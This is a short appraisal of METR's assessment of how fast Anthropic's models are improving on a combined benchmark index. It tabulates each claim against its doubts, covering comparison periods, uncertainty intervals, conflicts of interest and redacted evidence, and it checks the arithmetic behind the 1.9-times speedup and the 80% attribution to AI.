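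METR's assessment of Anthropic helps separate what a report states from what is sound. The same items apply to it, although it comes from an outside assessor rather than a system card. METR used the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, to estimate how fast the models were improving. The details in the table come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

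| Item | What METR stated | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Growth in AECI scores | Benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and progress on other work may differ |
| Comparison | Growth since October 2025 against growth from March 2024 | The earlier pace might have changed anyway |
| Uncertainty | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The interval doesn't cover the choice of method |
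| Other analyses | Between 1.1 and 2.9 times | Readers must decide which analysis is best |
| Other developers | 1.4 times when their models are included | Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks |
| Cause | AI perhaps accounts for 80% of the acceleration | This is a judgement, and METR calls it substantially uncertain |
| Interests | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models | Some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies |
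| Missing evidence | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Outsiders can't check how METR interpreted it |

A strict assessor could give this report eight out of eight, because stating that evidence is missing satisfies the item on missing evidence, just as stating that nobody was blinded satisfies an item on blinding.

The report has fairly good evidence that progress on these benchmarks sped up, since every analysis gave a speedup factor above 1, although the lowest was only 1.1. A doubling of the pace is less certain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3, and including other developers' models brings the estimate well below 2.

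The comparison has the same form as the interrupted time series used to study CONSORT for Abstracts. If β₁ is the earlier monthly gain and β₃ is the change in slope, then (β₁ + β₃) / β₁ = 1.9, so the monthly gain rose by 0.9β₁. A break in the trend does not identify its cause. Attributing 80% of the rise to AI would mean that AI added about 0.72β₁ a month and that progress would otherwise have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Readers can do that arithmetic from the published figures, but much of the evidence they would need to judge the 80% figure is confidential.
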